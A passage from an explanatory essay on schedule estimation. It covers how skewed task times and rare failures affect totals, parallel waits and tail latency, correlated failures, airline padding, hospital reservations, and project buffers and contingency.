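The total's mean, median and mode are all 80 hours, and its P90 is 120 hours. The typical-case and expected-value estimates differ by a factor of two for each task but are equal for the total, because a failure somewhere among 20 tasks is not rare. The 80-hour forecast is still rough, since it is exactly right 38% of the time and otherwise wrong by at least 40 hours.

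The forecast becomes more accurate relative to the total as the list gets longer. When tasks are independent, their variances add as well as their means. Each task has a variance of 76, so n tasks have a mean of 4n hours and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 8.7√n hours. The standard deviation is therefore 218% of the mean for one task, 49% for 20 tasks and 15% for 200.

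For 200 tasks, the mean total is 800 hours, the standard deviation is about 123 hours and the P90 is 960 hours. The total falls within 20% of the mean about 86% of the time. The typical-case estimates add up to 400 hours, but the work would take that little time only if none of the 200 tasks failed. The chance of that is about 1 in 28,500.

Even so, rare failures average out slowly. Jørgensen, in *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, describes a programming task with ordinary skew, which most likely takes 15 hours, averages 20 and sometimes takes 40 or 50. The total for ten such tasks has a mean of 200 hours and a standard deviation of about 22, or 11% of the mean. That total is steadier than the total for 200 tasks in the running example, where nearly all the uncertainty comes from about ten failures.

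Even ordinary skew is enough to make the sum of the most likely times too low. In Jørgensen's example, the most likely times add up to 150 hours, and the actual total is 99% likely to exceed that. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen make the same calculation for the drive to work. Over 200 drives, the most likely times add up to 6,000 minutes, the medians to 7,400 and the means to 8,000. When they simulated a year of driving 1,000 times, the totals clustered around 8,000 minutes, and even the lowest was far above 6,000. A driver who budgets by the most likely time will be about 33 hours short over the year, even without a rare failure such as a breakdown or accident.

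### Accurate estimates with an overrun in total

A project can therefore run late even if its estimators are slightly too pessimistic about most tasks. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report on an IT project with 443 tasks. The estimate was too low for 196 of them and too high for 215, yet the tasks took 3,130 hours in total, 15% more than the estimated 2,723. Some tasks took less than a tenth of their estimated time and others took four or five times their estimate. These errors do not cancel, because a task can't save more time than it was estimated to take.

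Jørgensen analysed what appear to be the same tasks, done by a team of seven developers at a Norwegian company. He left out three whose hours seemed wrongly logged. The most common ratio of actual to estimated time and the median ratio were both about 1.0, but the mean was 1.16. In a second data set of 42 small and medium-sized software projects, the most common ratio was again about 1.0, but the mean was 1.42. Jørgensen concludes that a company that adds up such "most likely" estimates should expect overruns of about 16% in the first case and 42% in the second, even if every estimate correctly gives the most likely time.

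That conclusion assumes that the estimators meant the most likely time and that large and small jobs overrun by similar proportions. Jørgensen asked for the most likely time in the 42 projects, but he only presumes that the task estimates meant the same. The second assumption is needed because an average of ratios gives every job the same weight. This makes little difference for the tasks, where the average ratio gives an overrun of 16% and the true figure was 15%, but it could matter more for the 42 projects.

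Larger collections of projects show the same pattern, with a bigger gap between the median and the mean. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a 2013 study by Budzier and Flyvbjerg of about 4,000 software projects, in which the median overrun was around 0% and the mean was 107%. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, a later paper that Budzier and Flyvbjerg also worked on, separates private from public projects. The median private project cost 0.9 times its estimate, but the mean ratio was 1.4. For public projects, the median was 1.0 and the mean 2.1. The two collections probably overlap, so their similar results shouldn't count as two independent findings.

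Bernhardsson independently found the same pattern when he tested his theory about developers on an online dataset of estimated and actual software times. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, and the mean was 1.81. He questions whether one dataset represents software development in general. But in all these collections, the typical job took about as long as estimated, even though the average was further off.

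### When one task dominates

In the calculation for 200 tasks, every task carried the same risk, but most real lists mix routine work with one or two poorly understood tasks. Bernhardsson simulated such lists using lognormal curves, giving every task a median of one week and varying only the uncertainty, σ. About two-thirds of outcomes lie between 0.6 and 1.6 weeks at σ = 0.5, between 0.4 and 2.7 weeks at σ = 1, and between 0.14 and 7.4 weeks at σ = 2.

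| Tasks in Bernhardsson's simulations | Sum of the medians (weeks) | Median total | Mean total | P99 of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with σ = 1 | 3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 18.9 |
| One each with σ = 0.5, 1 and 2 | 3 | 4.0 | 10.2 | 108.0 |
| Three with σ = 0.5, three with σ = 1, one with σ = 2 | 7 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 112.7 |

The two lists of three tasks have the same median total, so a planner who looks only at the typical case would see no difference between them. Their means differ by a factor of two and their 99th percentiles (P99) by a factor of almost six. In the second list, the most uncertain task has a P99 of 104.9 weeks, only about 3 weeks less than the P99 of the whole list. In the list of seven, the same task contributes 7.4 weeks of the 15.7-week mean, although its median is the same as the other tasks'.

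Adding more tasks makes the total predictable only if no single task can outweigh the rest. If a tail is fat enough, the mean is infinite and the average never settles. Bernhardsson advises finding the most uncertain tasks first, since they will determine the total. He says that for any project longer than a few weeks, a gut feeling based on how nervous he is about unexpected risks has been "vastly more accurate" than splitting the work into parts and adding up the estimates. That is one developer's experience, but the simulations suggest a reason for it. Someone who carefully estimates six routine tasks and then puts down "one week" for an uncertain seventh has left out nearly half of the expected work.

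### How people add estimates

Few companies seem to add mean estimates, which are the right ones to add. Jørgensen paid 44 small and medium-sized software companies in Europe and Asia for estimates and a description of how they had made them. Thirty-two added one figure per task, either without saying what the figure meant or with a label such as "most likely". Five used formal models that estimate the whole job at once. Only two worked out a mean for each task and added the means. Adding a margin to the total could in principle correct a sum of typical-case estimates, but only three companies did so, and a company cannot know how large the margin should be unless it knows how far its most likely values fall below the means.

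The two companies that added means got them from PERT, a planning method that asks for a minimum, a most likely and a maximum value for each task:

Mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6

This formula works tolerably when outcomes form a single cluster, but poorly when a rare failure takes much longer. If the minimum and most likely values are both 2 hours and the maximum is 42, the formula gives (2 + 8 + 42)/6 ≈ 8.7 hours, more than twice the true mean. The worst case gets a sixth of the weight whether its probability is 5% or one in a million. An estimator who has never seen the failure might give a maximum of 3 hours, and the formula would return about 2.2 hours.

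Jørgensen's own objection is that people give ranges that are far too narrow. In one of his earlier studies, software professionals gave ranges that they were 90% sure, or almost sure, would include the actual effort, but only about 30% of the ranges did. Among the surveyed companies that used three values, the typical range ran from 20% below the most likely value to 20% above it. When a range is symmetric around the most likely value, the formula returns that value, so estimating the low and high values doesn't change the result.

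Part of the difficulty is that people intuitively add uncertain quantities as if they were ordinary numbers. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022) call this the summation fallacy in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, which reports four studies of it. In the first two, professionals experienced in estimation gave totals that were inconsistent with their own estimates for the individual tasks. The third study traced the inconsistency to improper addition, which produced totals that were too low in some cases and too high in others, and ranges that were far too wide. The fourth suggested that people make the same mistake with uncertain quantities other than time.

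Adding the most likely values underestimates the total because it leaves out the long tail of every distribution. The project's upper limit will be too high if someone adds the 90% upper limits, since that assumes every task will go badly at once. A person can therefore give ranges that are too narrow for each task and, by adding up the limits, end up with a range that is too wide for the project. The two mistakes may partly cancel, but planners can't rely on that.

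### Tasks done at the same time

So far one worker has done the tasks in sequence. Suppose instead that 20 workers each take one task, all starting together, and that nobody can use the result until every task is finished. The time that matters is then the longest of the 20. Everything is ready after 2 hours only if no task fails, which happens 36% of the time. In the other 64% of cases everyone waits until hour 42. The average time until everything is ready is

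0.36 × 2 + 0.64 × 42 ≈ 28 hours

Adding the means gives the wrong estimate of the wait here, because the tasks overlap. It still gives the right estimate of total labour, which averages 80 hours however the team arranges the work. Replacing one worker with 20 shortens the average wait from 80 hours to 28, whereas the typical-case estimate of the wait is 2 hours.

When tasks run in parallel, one failure is enough to delay the whole group, though a second adds no further delay because everyone is already waiting for the first. This happens constantly in large computer systems. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) explains the problem in online services such as web search, where one request goes out to many servers and the user waits for all the replies. Suppose a server usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes more than a second once in 100 requests. A user who needs one server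 waits more than a second 1% of the time, but a user who needs 100 servers waits that long 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% of the time. Even if only one request in 10,000 is slow, almost one in five users will wait more than a second when the service needs 2,000 servers.

Measurements from a real Google service show the same pattern. The 99th-percentile time was 10 milliseconds for a single randomly chosen reply, 70 for the first 95% of replies, and 140 for all of them, so waiting for the slowest 5% accounted for half of the total. *PonyTail* (2026) describes the same situation in current data centres, where a user's request can trigger hundreds of simultaneous calls and the slowest one sets the response time. The paper therefore recommends speeding up the slowest requests directly, whereas engineers ordinarily work on the code that affects the most requests.

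Waiting can cost a lot when the machines are expensive. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examines how large AI models are trained on many processors that have to wait for one another. Slow workers held back 42.5% of the jobs studied and wasted 10.4% of all processor hours. About 1% of jobs lost at least 45% of their hours. In jobs that ran more than three times slower than they should have, fewer than 3% of the workers caused the slowdown. The researchers suspect faulty or badly configured servers. For those jobs, a planner would learn almost nothing about the running time from the speed of a typical worker.

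Dean and Barroso think it impractical to eliminate every cause of delay in a large system, so they look for ways to avoid waiting. One way is to send a second copy of a request to another server if the first doesn't reply promptly, and use whichever reply arrives first. In a test that read 1,000 values spread over 100 servers, sending a second copy after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile response time from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with only 2% more requests. Another way is to do without the last few replies. A search engine that has replies from most of its servers can show slightly incomplete results, because any one missing server is unlikely to have held the best answer. A builder waiting for the last of 20 permits usually can't request it from a second office or go ahead without it.

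### Failures with a shared cause

Tasks often fail for the same reason, but the calculations above assume that failures are independent. Suppose each task is installing the same software update on a different computer. Nine out of ten updates are sound, and 2% of their installations fail. The tenth conflicts with other software, and 32% of its installations fail. The overall failure rate is still 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, so a single installation has the same distribution as before. The table compares the totals for installing one update on 20 or 200 computers in sequence with the totals for independent failures.

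| Total time (hours) | 20 tasks, independent | 20 tasks, shared cause | 200 tasks, independent | 200 tasks, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 80 | 800 | 800 |
| Median | 80 | 40 | 800 | 560 |
| P95 | 160 | 280 | 1,000 | 2,960 |
| Standard deviation | 39 | 80 | 123 | 729 |

Means add whether or not tasks are independent, so the mean total does not change, but nearly everything else about the total does. With 200 computers, a sound update takes about 560 hours and a bad one about 2,960, and the total is almost never close to the 800-hour mean. The whole batch behaves like one large task that rarely fails, so the planner faces the same choice between typical-case and expected-value estimates as before, at a hundred times the size or more.

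More computers would not help. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, a measure of how strongly they vary together, and each task has variance v, the variance of the total is

n v (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

When tasks are independent, ρ is zero and the spread shrinks relative to the mean as n grows. Here ρ is about 0.17, which is enough to keep the standard deviation at 90% of the mean or more, even for a million installations. The relative spread is smaller if the worker installs different updates with unrelated faults. Ten updates on 20 computers each also make 200 tasks with a mean of 800 hours, but the standard deviation falls from 729 hours to 254. A planner deciding whether to trust an average should therefore count the independent causes of failure before the tasks.

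Records that look independent can hide a shared risk. Someone who has seen about 2% of perhaps a thousand installations fail across five sound updates may feel very sure of that rate, but they have only five observations of the most important risk, which is that an update itself is faulty.

Tasks are also linked when one determines the size of another. In *The world is probabilistic and skewed*, Jørgensen gives the example of a software project with ten development tasks, each most likely to take 10 hours. Five supporting activities, such as testing and administration, are each most likely to take 20% of the total development time. Adding the most likely values gives 100 + 100 = 200 hours. If the activities' times are skewed but independent, a simulation gives a mean of 251 hours and a P90 of 290. When the supporting work grows with the development work, the mean rises to 288 and the P90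 to 361.

The higher mean is consistent with the rule that means add. If testing takes a fifth of the development time, and development usually runs past its most likely value, then the mean testing time is higher than a planner would calculate from that most likely value. The link also widens the spread, because one slow piece of development now lengthens five other activities.

The link between tasks is stronger when a failure in one spreads to others. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* simulated projects with 300 components, each costing one unit if nothing went wrong. In every run, one randomly chosen component overran by between 0.1 and 280 units, with every amount in that range equally likely. The same overrun then passed to every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly. About half of the components had no dependents, most of the others had between one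 and five, one had 25, and one had 75.

Without any links, the worst possible project would have cost 580 units instead of 300, less than twice the plan. With links, the 5,000 simulated projects had a fat tail of the same general shape as the real cost data, even though no single component had one. Links alone can therefore turn moderate risks into extreme ones, but the simulation is weaker evidence that this happens in actual projects. This is because its tail starts at about 29 times the planned cost, compared with twice the planned cost in the real data, and because the researchers made a severe assumption for simplicity, that an overrun passes on at full strength.

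When tasks are done at the same time, a shared cause of failure can make it more likely that none of them is delayed. If 20 people install the same update in parallel, nobody has to wait in 60% of cases, compared with 36% when failures are independent, because the failures are concentrated in a few bad updates. Dean and Barroso describe engineers who use this effect deliberately. Servers occasionally slow down for maintenance, and if each does so at its own time, some server is always slow and nearly every request is delayed. If they all do the work at once, only the requests that arrive in that short period are slow. But sending a second copy of a request helps only if whatever delayed the first server did not also delay the second.

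## What does padding cost in practice?

A planner who knows what an idle hour and a late hour cost can calculate how much padding to add. Few organizations have recorded those costs, and the people who set schedules often bear the consequences of idle time or of lateness, but not both. Airlines and hospitals are good test cases because they record both the time they allowed and the time each job took, so researchers can compare the two to see which outcomes the schedulers were planning for.

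### Flights that arrive late on average

In *Why Do Airlines Systematically Schedule Their Flights to Arrive Late?*, Mayer and Sinai (2003) studied nearly 67 million US flights from 1988 to 2000. Flights took an average of 117 minutes from leaving the departure gate to reaching the arrival gate, and scheduled times also averaged 117 minutes. But planes left the gate 7.8 minutes late on average, so the average flight arrived more than 7 minutes late.

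The push-back delay looks much more like a task with a rare failure than the gate-to-gate time does. Its median was only 1.9 minutes, but its 90th percentile was 29 minutes. The gate-to-gate time was steadier, with a median of 113 minutes and a 90th percentile of 126. Airlines scheduled about a minute more for each extra minute in a flight's median gate-to-gate time, but hardly any more for an extra minute in its median push-back delay. They could have predicted much of the delay, since it follows the seasons and the time of day. They scheduled an average of 117 minutes for flights in both January and October, although the January flights took 127 minutes and the October flights 122.

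Even for the gate-to-gate time, the schedules depended mostly on how long a flight took on good days. If a flight's 10th percentile was ten minutes longer, with the other percentiles unchanged, the airline scheduled 3.6 minutes more, compared with about 15 seconds more if the 90th percentile was ten minutes longer.

Mayer and Sinai think the most likely explanation is crew pay. Airlines pay pilots and flight attendants for the scheduled or actual time, whichever is longer. Suppose a flight is equally likely to take 104, 109, 113, 117 or 126 minutes, which is roughly the spread of an average flight in their data. An airline that schedules 113 minutes pays the crew for 116.4 minutes on average. If it schedules 126 minutes, it always pays for 126. The extra padding costs the airline almost 10 minutes of crew pay per flight, while most of the benefit goes to the passengers.

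An airline might also keep schedules short to get more use out of its aircraft. A plane that arrives early can't take off again before its next scheduled departure, so padding can leave it idle. That reason doesn't apply to the last flight of the day, because the plane stays at the gate overnight anyway. Mayer and Sinai found that airlines scheduled the last flight much like the others, which favours the crew-pay explanation. But airlines cut less time from the last flight when its duration was unpredictable, so aircraft use is probably part of the reason.

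Regulation may explain why the schedules were so close to the median. Federal limits on crews' working hours implicitly require airlines to schedule about the median or mean gate-to-gate time, but waiting at the gate doesn't count toward a pilot's flying hours. The airlines may therefore have chosen the shortest schedule they were allowed, rather than aiming for the median.

Later schedules gave more weight to moderately slow flights, but still very little to the slowest. Hao and Hansen (2013), in *How Airlines Set Scheduled Block Times*, compared US schedules for 2010 with gate-to-gate times a year earlier. For each gap between successive percentiles, they estimated how the schedule changed when the gap widened by a minute, which makes every flight beyond it a minute slower. The table shows their results in seconds, alongside the changes two simple rules would produce.

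| Gap that widens by one minute | Time airlines added | Time added if the schedule were the mean | Time added if the schedule were the 70th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th to 60th percentile | 28 s | 27 s | 60 s |
| 60th to 70th | 14 s | 21 s | 60 s |
| 70th to 80th | 4.5 s | 15 s | 0 s |
| 80th to 90th | 4 s | 9 s | 0 s |
| 90th to the slowest flight | 0.5 s | 3 s | 0 s |

In the running example, all the failures fall in the slowest tenth. A scheduler who followed the airlines' pattern would leave them out almost entirely.

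A large US airline told Hao and Hansen that it sets scheduled flight times by aiming for the 65th to 75th percentile of past gate-to-gate times. It aims lower at its main hub, where an early plane may have to wait for a free gate. Before choosing the percentile, its schedulers delete outliers, generally using the standard deviation. Removing them has little effect on a 70th percentile. The schedulers rarely consider delays at the departure gate. Airlines make some correction afterwards. *Block time reliability and scheduled block time setting* (Hao and Hansen, 2014) found that poor punctuality in one year led to longer schedules the next.

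An airline's reputation for punctuality can depend largely on which percentile of flight times it uses to set its schedule. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Scheduled block time setting and on-time performance of U.S. and Chinese airlines*, found that Chinese airlines based their schedules on the fastest flights, while US airlines also considered average and moderately slow ones. They then used each country's method to predict schedules for the other's airlines. Chinese airlines would have been as punctual as US ones if they had used US-style schedules, and US airlines would have been slightly less punctual than Chinese ones if they had used Chinese-style schedules. Only the timetables differ in this comparison, so it doesn't show that any passenger would have arrived sooner.

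### More padding and more long delays

US airlines have added a lot of padding since the period that Mayer and Sinai studied. Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem (2018), in *Where did the time go?*, followed 43 million flights on routes that the same airline served every year from 1997 to 2017. The average actual time rose from 141 minutes to 145, while the average scheduled time rose from 142 to 151. On Delta's route from Albuquerque to Atlanta, the flight took 170 minutes in 1997 and 174 in 2017, but the scheduled time rose from 167 minutes to 183. By 2017, 88% of scheduled times were longer than the route's historical average.

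Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 95% of the growth in padding to airlines aiming for better punctuality, and very little to flights becoming less predictable. Competition seems to hold padding down. Airlines tended to shorten their scheduled times when a competitor entered a route and lengthen them when one left. Passengers comparing flights may notice a shorter trip more readily than a better on-time record.

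More recent evidence suggests that the padding has stayed. *Airlines Are Padding Flight Times. It's Not Your Imagination* (The New York Times, 2024) compares flights from New York's Kennedy Airport to Los Angeles with those of 1995.

The trip now takes 18 minutes longer on average, but the airlines schedule 23 minutes more for it, and the share of flights arriving after the scheduled time has fallen from 51% to 37%.

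*Harvard researcher unearths data airlines don’t want you to notice* (Roytburg, 2025) reports on an analysis of more than 30 years of US flight data by Maxwell Tabarrok, a doctoral student in economics. He found that airlines now add about 20 minutes of padding on average, and that delays of three hours or more are four times as common as 30 years ago. Padding does little to shorten those delays. With 20 extra minutes in the schedule, a flight that would have been 30 minutes late is only 10 minutes late, which counts as on time because the US Department of Transportation allows 15 minutes' grace. A flight that would have been three hours late is still 2 hours and 40 minutes late. An airline can therefore improve its punctuality figures even as long delays become more common.

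Tabarrok values the padding at roughly $6 billion a year in lost passenger time, based on average wages. That is closer to a gross cost than a net one, because passengers get some of the time back when a padded flight lands early, and those on a slow flight at least had a realistic arrival time to plan around. O'Neil-Dunne and a co-author, writing for the aviation consultancy AirInsight, estimate that the time the nine largest US airlines spent on padding in 2019 was worth about $2.6 billion, enough to buy more than 43 new planes at $60 million each. This figure is rough, and any total depends heavily on what counts as padding. Zhang and colleagues count only time above a route's historical average, which came to 4.6% of the schedule in 2017, or about 7 minutes. The average was about 31 minutes in 2018 when measured from the fastest flight by the same type of aircraft on the same route.

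The 31-minute figure comes from *Gauging the Effectiveness of Airline Schedule Buffers in Reducing Arrival Delays* (Brueckner, Czerny and Gaggero, 2024), which measured the effect of padding on about 4.2 million flights. Airlines add more padding to flights they expect to run late, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the researchers relied on differences in padding that they could predict from the same airline's other routes of similar length. An extra minute of scheduled flight time reduced the average arrival delay by 0.57 minutes. If early arrivals count as zero delay, because passengers gain nothing from them, the reduction was only 0.24 minutes. At that rate, an airline has to add about four minutes to the schedule to spare passengers one minute of lateness.

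A 2019 presentation from the Thayer School of Engineering at Dartmouth gives a much larger figure, associating each extra minute of padding with 1.4 minutes less delay. The presentation compares yearly averages, so its figure may also reflect other improvements made in the same years. Padding one flight can also keep later flights from starting late, but the estimate by Brueckner and colleagues is probably the better guide to how much a minute of padding reduces the padded flight's own delay.

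Whether the padding is worth its cost is harder to determine. Hao and Hansen cite an estimate that an extra minute of either padding or average delay raises an airline's variable costs by about 0.6%. If a minute of padding removes 0.57 minutes of delay, it saves about 0.34% and costs 0.6%, for a net cost of about 0.26%. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different data, and it leaves out what passengers would pay to arrive on time. Brueckner and colleagues say they can't judge whether the buffers are the right size, because the necessary cost data aren't readily available.

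### Working out a hospital's costs from its reservations

When nobody has recorded the costs, researchers can try to infer them from decisions. Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, did this for 258 heart operations at one hospital. The hospital had to reserve operating-room time for each patient. Reserving too much left the room idle, and reserving too little made the staff work late. The researchers assumed the hospital had chosen the reservations with the lowest expected cost, then used the critical ratio in reverse to find the costs that would make those reservations the best ones.

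A simplified version of the calculation uses only the share of operations that overran. Operations combining several procedures, which made up a fifth of the cases, overran 75% of the time, and the rest overran about 60% of the time. Overall, about 63% overran and 37% finished within the reserved time. If 37% is the critical ratio, an idle hour must cost 0.63/0.37 = 1.7 times as much as an hour of overrun. The full analysis, which allows for differences between patients, procedures and surgeons, similarly found that the hospital behaved as if idle time cost about 60% more than overrun time.

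That is surprising, because overtime usually costs more than regular hours. Earlier operating-room research by Strum and colleagues had estimated that an overrun hour costs about twice as much as an idle one. At that ratio, the hospital should have reserved time up to the 67th percentile of duration. On the curve Olivares and colleagues fitted, that is roughly 385 minutes for an operation of average length. The average reservation was 338 minutes, and the average operation took 367.

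The hospital may have cared more about idle rooms, or it may have expected operations to be shorter than they were. Both would produce the same reservations, so the records alone can't show which explanation is right. Olivares and colleagues used outside evidence that surgical forecasts run about 20% too low. With that correction, an idle hour costs about half as much as an hour of overrun, which is in line with Strum and colleagues. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the 20% figure rests partly on the same study by Strum and colleagues.

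However, there is some evidence of biased forecasts in the hospital's records. Emergency operations overran 54% of the time, compared with 64% for the others. Surgeons may give low estimates for routine cases to fit them into the day, which they don't need to do to get a room for an urgent patient. The time reserved also rose too little for complicated operations, which could be simple overconfidence. Olivares and colleagues warn against applying their cost figures to other hospitals because this one had an unusual arrangement, with a single room for heart surgery and rarely more than one operation per surgeon per day.

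The same method has produced a similar puzzle for airlines. *The Impact of Airline Flight Schedules on Flight Delays* (Deshpande and Arıkan, 2012) applied it to US flights in 2007 and found that for a large fraction of them, the implied cost of arriving late was lower than the implied cost of arriving early. Airlines may well weigh the costs this way, since passengers bear much of the cost of a late flight. But here too, overly optimistic forecasts would produce the same result. A manager who sees frequent overruns should check the forecasts before concluding that anyone chose to accept the overruns.

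### Does spare time get used up?

Padding would cost more than these calculations suggest if people worked more slowly whenever they had more time. Cyril Northcote Parkinson proposed this in a humorous 1955 essay in *The Economist*, and "Parkinson's law" now usually means that work expands to fill the time available.

If the law held strictly, padding a task to its mean would raise the mean above the new allowance. Suppose each task in the running example gets 4 hours, and every ordinary task expands from 2 hours to 4. The mean is then 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 42 = 5.9 hours. If the planner raises the allowance to 5.9 hours, the mean rises to 7.7. The allowance equals the mean only at 42 hours, when every ordinary task takes as long as a failed one.

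Experiments suggest that the real effect can be much smaller. Chicago Booth Review (2014) describes seven experiments by Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky, in which some participants acted as workers, solving online jigsaw puzzles under various time limits, and others acted as managers. Workers with longer limits took only slightly more time, but the managers expected them to take much longer. A longer limit also made the puzzle seem like more work.

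Goswami and Urminsky think people learn this from everyday life, where bigger jobs usually come with later deadlines. A deadline is therefore a reasonable clue to the size of a job, but it misleads people when it was set for other reasons. The mistake can be expensive. In one experiment, most managers paid a flat fee to workers with a long time limit because they expected it to be cheaper than paying by the minute. The workers finished sooner than the managers had expected, and paying by the minute would have been cheaper.

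This may help explain why so many people believe in Parkinson's law. It also gives planners a reason, unrelated to slow workers, to be careful with padding. If a manager takes the 4 hours in the schedule as the size of the task, the next estimate may start from 4 hours, and someone may pad it again.

The puzzles are a limited test because they were short and the workers had little reason to linger. An employee with a month to write a report can start late, do other work first or keep improving the draft. If ordinary tasks expanded to fill a tenth of their spare time, padding each task to 4 hours would raise the average total for 20 tasks from 80 hours to about 84. If they filled all of it, the average would be 118 hours. The experiments make the lower figure more plausible for small, clearly defined tasks, but they don't show whether the same is true of a month-long report.

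Some of the spare time in flight schedules may be lost. In Brueckner and colleagues' model, an extra minute of scheduled flight time should reduce the arrival delay by a full minute, but they estimated a reduction of only 0.57 minutes, possibly because crews with time to spare fly or taxi more slowly. The researchers didn't test this, and the gap could also come from how they measured padding.

Spare time can also go to waste when everyone works at full speed. Suppose one worker does the 20 tasks in 4-hour slots, and no task can start before its slot, just as a plane can't leave before its scheduled departure. If nothing fails, the worker finishes at hour 78, compared with hour 40 if each task starts as soon as the last one ends. If one task fails, the worker finishes at hour 99 on average, instead of hour 80. Before the failure, the worker finishes each task early but has to wait for the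 next slot, so the time saved can't offset the delay.

### One buffer for the whole project

Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who became a management writer, proposed a way to avoid this waste in his 1997 novel *Critical Chain*. He argued that people pad each task to protect themselves and then lose the padding by starting late, working more slowly or keeping quiet when they finish early. His method moves the padding from the tasks to the end of the project:

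1. The planner replaces the padded estimate for each task with its median, a time that the worker has about an even chance of meeting.
2. The planner finds the critical chain, which is the longest sequence of tasks that have to follow one another, either because one needs the result of another or because the same person or machine does both.
3. The planner puts a single project buffer after the last task in the chain. A common rule makes it half as long as the padding removed from the chain.
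4. Wherever a side branch joins the chain, the planner adds a smaller buffer to the branch, so that a short delay there doesn't hold up the chain.
5. Workers have no deadlines for individual tasks. They start as soon as the previous task is done, do one task at a time and hand over the result immediately.
6. The manager compares how much of the buffer is gone with how much of the chain is finished, and steps in if the buffer is running out too fast.

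Suppose one worker does 20 tasks from the running example, all in the critical chain, with no side branches. The medians add up to 40 hours. With a shared buffer of 80 hours, which covers two failures, the planner promises the work in 120 hours and meets that deadline 92.5% of the time. On average, about 44 hours of the buffer go unused. Padding each task for its own failure would add 800 hours, of which 760 would go unused on average.

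Sharing the buffer saves this much even if nobody wastes padding. But the planner still has to choose the buffer's size, and the common rules for choosing it work badly when failures are rare.

| How the planner sets the shared buffer | Buffer (hours) | Total allowed (hours) | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the removed padding, if the padded estimates were P90s | 0 | 40 | 36% |
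| Mean total minus median tasks | 40 | 80 | 74% |
| P90 of the total | 80 | 120 | 92.5% |
| P95 of the total | 120 | 160 | 98.4% |
| Square-root rule, if the padded estimates were 42 hours | 179 | 219 | 99.7% |
| Half the removed padding, if the padded estimates were 42 hours | 400 | 440 | almost 100% |

If workers give their 90th percentile as a safe estimate, they say 2 hours, the same as the median, so the planner has no padding to remove and the rule produces no buffer. If they give 42 hours instead, the rule produces a buffer of 400 hours, enough for ten failures. The square-root rule, a common alternative, squares the padding removed from each task, adds the squares and takes the square root. This accounts for how rarely independent tasks all go wrong together, but it also gives no buffer if the safe estimates are 2 hours. For tasks like these, the planner has to estimate the chance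 and size of the failure and calculate the total from them.

The evidence for Goldratt's assumptions is mixed. He assumed that people pad their estimates, but in the software data that Jørgensen and others collected, the median task took about as long as estimated. A manager who halves such estimates to remove padding will get numbers that are far too low. The puzzle experiments only weakly support the idea that workers use up spare time. There is better evidence that early finishes go to waste, at least where work has to wait for a scheduled start, as flights do. Companies that adopted Goldratt's method have reported much shorter projects, but they rarely compare them with similar projects run the old way. These companies also tend to change other habits at the same time, such as how many jobs each person juggles, so the buffer may not explain all of the improvement.

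Tracking the buffer is also less useful when failures are rare and large. If many tasks run slightly over, the buffer shrinks gradually, and the manager has time to react. In the running example, an 80-hour buffer is untouched until a failure uses half of it at once. If that happens on the second task, half the buffer is gone with a tenth of the tasks done. This would normally call for action, but the chance of finishing in time is still 77%. That chance, recalculated from the remaining tasks, is a better guide for the manager than the share of the buffer used.

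Padding protects less against failures that share a cause, though the chance of finishing on time hardly reflects this. If the 20 tasks are installations of one software update, and one update in ten is faulty as in the earlier example, an 80-hour buffer is still enough about 90% of the time. But when the update is faulty, the work takes 296 hours on average, 176 more than the planner promised.

A shared buffer is also easy to cut because it is visible. A manager who sees 40 hours of work followed by 80 unassigned hours may ask the team to finish in 60. Padding hidden in 20 separate estimates is harder to find, which may be one reason people hide it there. To defend the buffer, the planner has to show that failures use an average of 36 of its 80 hours, and that without it the project would be late 64% of the time.

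Finally, one buffer at the end protects only the end date. That is enough if a single customer is waiting for all 20 tasks, but not if 20 customers are each waiting for one. If the planner promises each customer the median time, the tenth customer expects the result at hour 20 and has a 40% chance of getting it late, because a failure in any of the first ten tasks would delay it. Similarly, spare time at the end of an aircraft's day doesn't help passengers on its morning flights, so the airline has to add some padding to each flight or to the time on the ground between flights.

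## How do large projects budget for unlikely disasters?

A shared buffer suits 20 similar tasks because at least one will probably fail, and the planner can allow for one or two failures. An agency usually builds a particular tunnel or spacecraft only once, and a single accident may cost more than the project's whole reserve. The agency also has to ask someone to fund a loss that will probably never happen.

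### Two ways to set a contingency

Contingency is money or time that planners add to a project's budget because they expect its risks, taken together, to use it. A simple way to calculate it is to multiply each risk's probability by its cost and add up the results. *Risk Analysis and Contingency Determination Using Expected Value* (2021), from AACE International, a professional association for cost engineers, gives the example of a 10% chance that extreme cold slows the work and adds $10,000 in labour. That risk adds $1,000 to the contingency. Ten risks like it give a contingency of $10,000, which is enough to pay for exactly one of them if it occurs.

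No part of this money is reserved for a particular risk, because the method assumes that only some of the risks will occur and nobody knows which. If the cold weather never comes and the manager gives back the $1,000 budgeted for it, the remaining $9,000 can't pay for any of the other nine risks. AACE International therefore calls it illogical to release contingency each time a risk passes without occurring. If the ten risks are independent, the full $10,000 is enough about 74% of the time.

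The other common method is simulation. The planner replaces fixed figures in the estimate, such as the price of concrete, with ranges. A computer picks a value from each range, randomly determines whether each separate risk occurs, and adds up the cost. It repeats this thousands of times, and planners then set the budget according to the share of the totals they want to cover. For AACE International's ten risks, the P80 is $20,000 and the P95 is $30,000.

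If a simulation treats linked costs as independent, its totals will vary too little. Even 50 cost items form 1,225 pairs that might be linked, so the Commonwealth of Australia's *Supplementary Guidance Note 3A* (2023) recommends simulating the underlying causes, such as low labour productivity. A project rarely has more than about 20 causes that matter.

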